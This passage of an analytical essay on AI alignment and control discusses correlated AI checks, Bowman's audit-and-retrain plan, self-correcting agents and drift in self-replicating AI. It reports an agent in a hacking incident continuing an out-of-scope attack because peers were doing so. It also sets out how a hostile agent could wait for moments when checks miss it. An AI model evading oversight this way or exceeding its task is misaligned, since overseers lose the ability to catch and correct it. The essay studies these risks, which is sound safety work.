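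The agent is almost certain to break its specification, but irreversible harm is very unlikely. Much of the case for accepting imperfect control has this form. However, the result depends on the assumption of independence at least as much as on the individual probabilities.

Suppose the three checks are AI models trained on much the same data as the agent, and that one in 20 of the agent's errors comes from a mistake the checks also learned. All three will approve those errors. The share of errors that goes uncaught rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5.1 per cent, and the chance that at least one goes uncaught from 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. A fourth check that had learned the same mistakes would make almost no difference.

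Errors can also share a cause. An average error rate of one in a million could mean 999 runs with no errors and one run in which a single wrong belief leads to 10,000. Großmann quotes an agent involved in the 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent had noted that the attack was outside the intended task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If agents treat each other's conduct as permission, they are not independent safeguards.

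The calculation fails if the agent works against the checks, because the figure of one in 1,000 describes accidental errors. Similarly, a network's tolerance of random damage is a poor guide to its tolerance of deliberate changes. An agent that wants to do something forbidden can wait until it expects every check to miss it. If one action in 1,000 gives it such an opening, it will have about 10,000 openings in ten million actions, and it has to recognise only one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time when it thinks it has found an opening, its first attempt will probably succeed. If it can't recognise openings at all, the checks will catch its first attempt 999 times in 1,000, and people will learn that they have a hostile agent. Safety therefore depends heavily on how well the agent can predict the checks, which tests on accidental errors don't measure.

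### Catching misalignment and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers* (Bowman, 2025) builds a whole strategy on catching failures. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, takes the name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. His plan is for early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, and goes like this:

1. Train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with the usual methods.
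2. Audit it several times along the way, using many different techniques, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again.
4. Release the model once the signs have stopped, and keep monitoring it. If a serious sign appears later, return to step 3.

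If the same failure keeps coming back, the developers should change plans. Bowman hypothesizes that the loop will usually end after fairly few attempts, with a model that is very likely to be aligned. He expects about half a dozen good methods to be enough, because a model of this kind couldn't evade all of them at once.

Bowman largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. He keeps the standard of avoiding irreversible harm, which he hopes to meet by catching misalignment early enough. He doesn't require an agent that never departs from its specification or a specification that captures everything people intend, and he doesn't state a bound on the failure rate.

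Repeating the loop has a cost, as Bowman acknowledges. Suppose a share *a* of training attempts produces an aligned model, which always passes the audits, while a misaligned model passes with probability *m*. The developers stop at the first model that passes. The chance that this model is misaligned is

(1 − *a*)*m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

If half of all training attempts succeed and audits miss one misaligned model in 1,000, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is about 0.1 per cent. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the chance is about 9 per cent with the same audits, and about 91 per cent with weak audits that miss one misaligned model in ten. The audits alone therefore can't be used to estimate safety without some idea of how often training goes wrong. Repeated changes may also remove the signs of misalignment without removing the cause, which would make audits miss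 more misaligned models over time. Bowman thinks thousands of repetitions might do little harm with a full set of excellent methods, but that a handful could be too many with only two or three.

Safety without perfect control at the first attempt depends on detecting misalignment. Bowman wrote that researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed, but they wouldn't have seen a case that everybody missed. METR has also raised doubts about Anthropic's methods. Bowman recommends having researchers build deliberately misaligned models to try to beat the audits. If they succeed, the audits need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because researchers can try only a few of the ways in which a model might be misaligned.

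Bowman expects the plan to start failing once models reason much better than people do, especially about AI safety. He hopes that by then aligned models from the earlier stage will be doing much of the safety research. By October 2026 models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they were already well beyond ordinary experts in some areas. This makes it harder to rely on the assumption that models are at human level, though it doesn't show that they can outwit an audit.

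### Would a nearly aligned agent correct itself?

An agent might help to correct its own faults. Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent that starts close enough to full alignment will move the rest of the way. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to full alignment. The agent would work out that its makers had wanted it to serve their values, realise that its present goals only approximated those values, and study people to improve the goals.

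Dearnaley gives three conditions:

- The agent has to be willing to change its own preferences. It can't use those preferences to decide whether to change them, because they will always favour themselves.
- The changes have to aim at what people want, so the agent must already care about that.
- The changes have to make progress overall without carrying the agent out of the basin on the way. This is a hard research project, so the agent and the people working with it need to be good at research.

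A simple model shows why the last condition matters. Let *e* measure how far the agent's goals are from what people want, and suppose each revision leaves a fraction *r* of the old gap and adds a new mistake of size *s*:

new *e* = *r* × *e* + *s*

With *r* = 0.5 and no new mistakes, a gap of 8 falls to 4, then 2, then 1, and eventually almost disappears. If every revision also adds a mistake of size 1, the gap falls from 8 to 5, then 3.5, and eventually settles at 2. An agent can therefore correct most of its faults and still never become fully aligned. If *r* is above 1, the gap grows.

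The condition about caring is the most doubtful. Dearnaley argues that a constructed agent, unlike an evolved animal, has whatever purpose its makers intended, and that a well-informed agent would recognise this. The agent probably would, but it might still not care. Dearnaley accepts that the agent must care at the start, so people would still have to succeed on the first critical try. The argument implies that they have more room for error, but nobody knows how much more.

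On this view, the specification should eventually capture people's intentions, but it doesn't have to at first. Early departures from the specification are acceptable as long as none causes irreversible harm or makes the agent unwilling to be corrected.

### Systems that keep changing

The opposite view is that small gaps in control grow. *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show* (Ellen, 2023) presents Forrest Landry's argument about AI that can maintain and reproduce its own parts. To stay aligned, such an AI has to keep sensing the effects of its actions, comparing them with its values and correcting the differences, but each step misses something. Meanwhile, its hardware and code keep changing, and any variation that helps itself survive or be copied tends to become more common, whether or not anybody chose it. Machines can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so this selection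 would gradually make the world unfit for people. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years.

An objector replied that an aligned superintelligence would notice this danger and prevent it by using error-correcting codes to keep its copies from changing. Ellen answered that such codes protect stored bits but don't keep a program's behavior from changing in new surroundings. Tracking all the effects of one circuit also takes many circuits, so no system can track all the effects of its own parts.

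That last point seems right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. A thermostat tracks almost nothing about the air in a room, yet it keeps the temperature within a degree or two because it only has to correct the relevant changes faster than they build up. The real question, as Ellen says, is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. The informal argument shows that control is always incomplete, but it gives little reason to think that incomplete control is insufficient.

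The worry about long periods is more persuasive. If the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 0.1 per cent a year, a system has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 years without one. Ellen and Landry therefore have good reason to reject a fixed bound on the failure rate as a definition of safety. They require that no irreversible harm ever occurs, and argue that this is unattainable. But the risk could fall over time. If it were 1 per cent in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2 per cent, however long the system ran. Perpetual safety would then require the risk to keep falling, but not to reach zero in any decade.

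### Rare failures in a large society

Großmann also doubts that a low failure rate is enough, but for reasons that apply to AI already in use. Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, an AI that can copy itself may spread one failure to many systems, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment. In the example with three independent checks, the chance of irreversible harm was about one in 10,000. If 1,000 companies each ran such an agent, the chance that at least one would suffer such harm would be nearly 10 per cent.

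Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. A large number of failures doesn't by itself show danger either, since a thousand wrong refunds in a thousand shops are a nuisance that each shop can correct separately. A failure that could spread is more serious, because the damage may grow faster than people can repair it.

Großmann also argues that people's values conflict and change, partly because of AI itself, so there may be no fixed intention for a specification to capture. Even if there were, nobody could guarantee that an agent would follow it in every situation. Agents that behave well individually can also do harm together. Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. The result does not prove that the individual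 agents were fully aligned, as Großmann points out, but it does count against certifying agents one at a time.

Großmann argues that perfect adherence and a complete specification are unattainable, and that a low failure rate is not enough. The remaining aim is to limit harm by continually watching how AI affects society and reconsidering where to allow it. If agents flood a public body with applications, for instance, their developers and the body should work out a response together. Großmann warns that waiting for a complete solution to alignment could delay such measures, and criticises MIRI's demand that development stop until somebody has found one.

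The advice is sensible for harms that leave public bodies able to respond, as most of Großmann's examples do. It is a much weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who worries about a failure after which nobody could respond. To address that case, the process would have to include deciding beforehand which systems not to build or connect.
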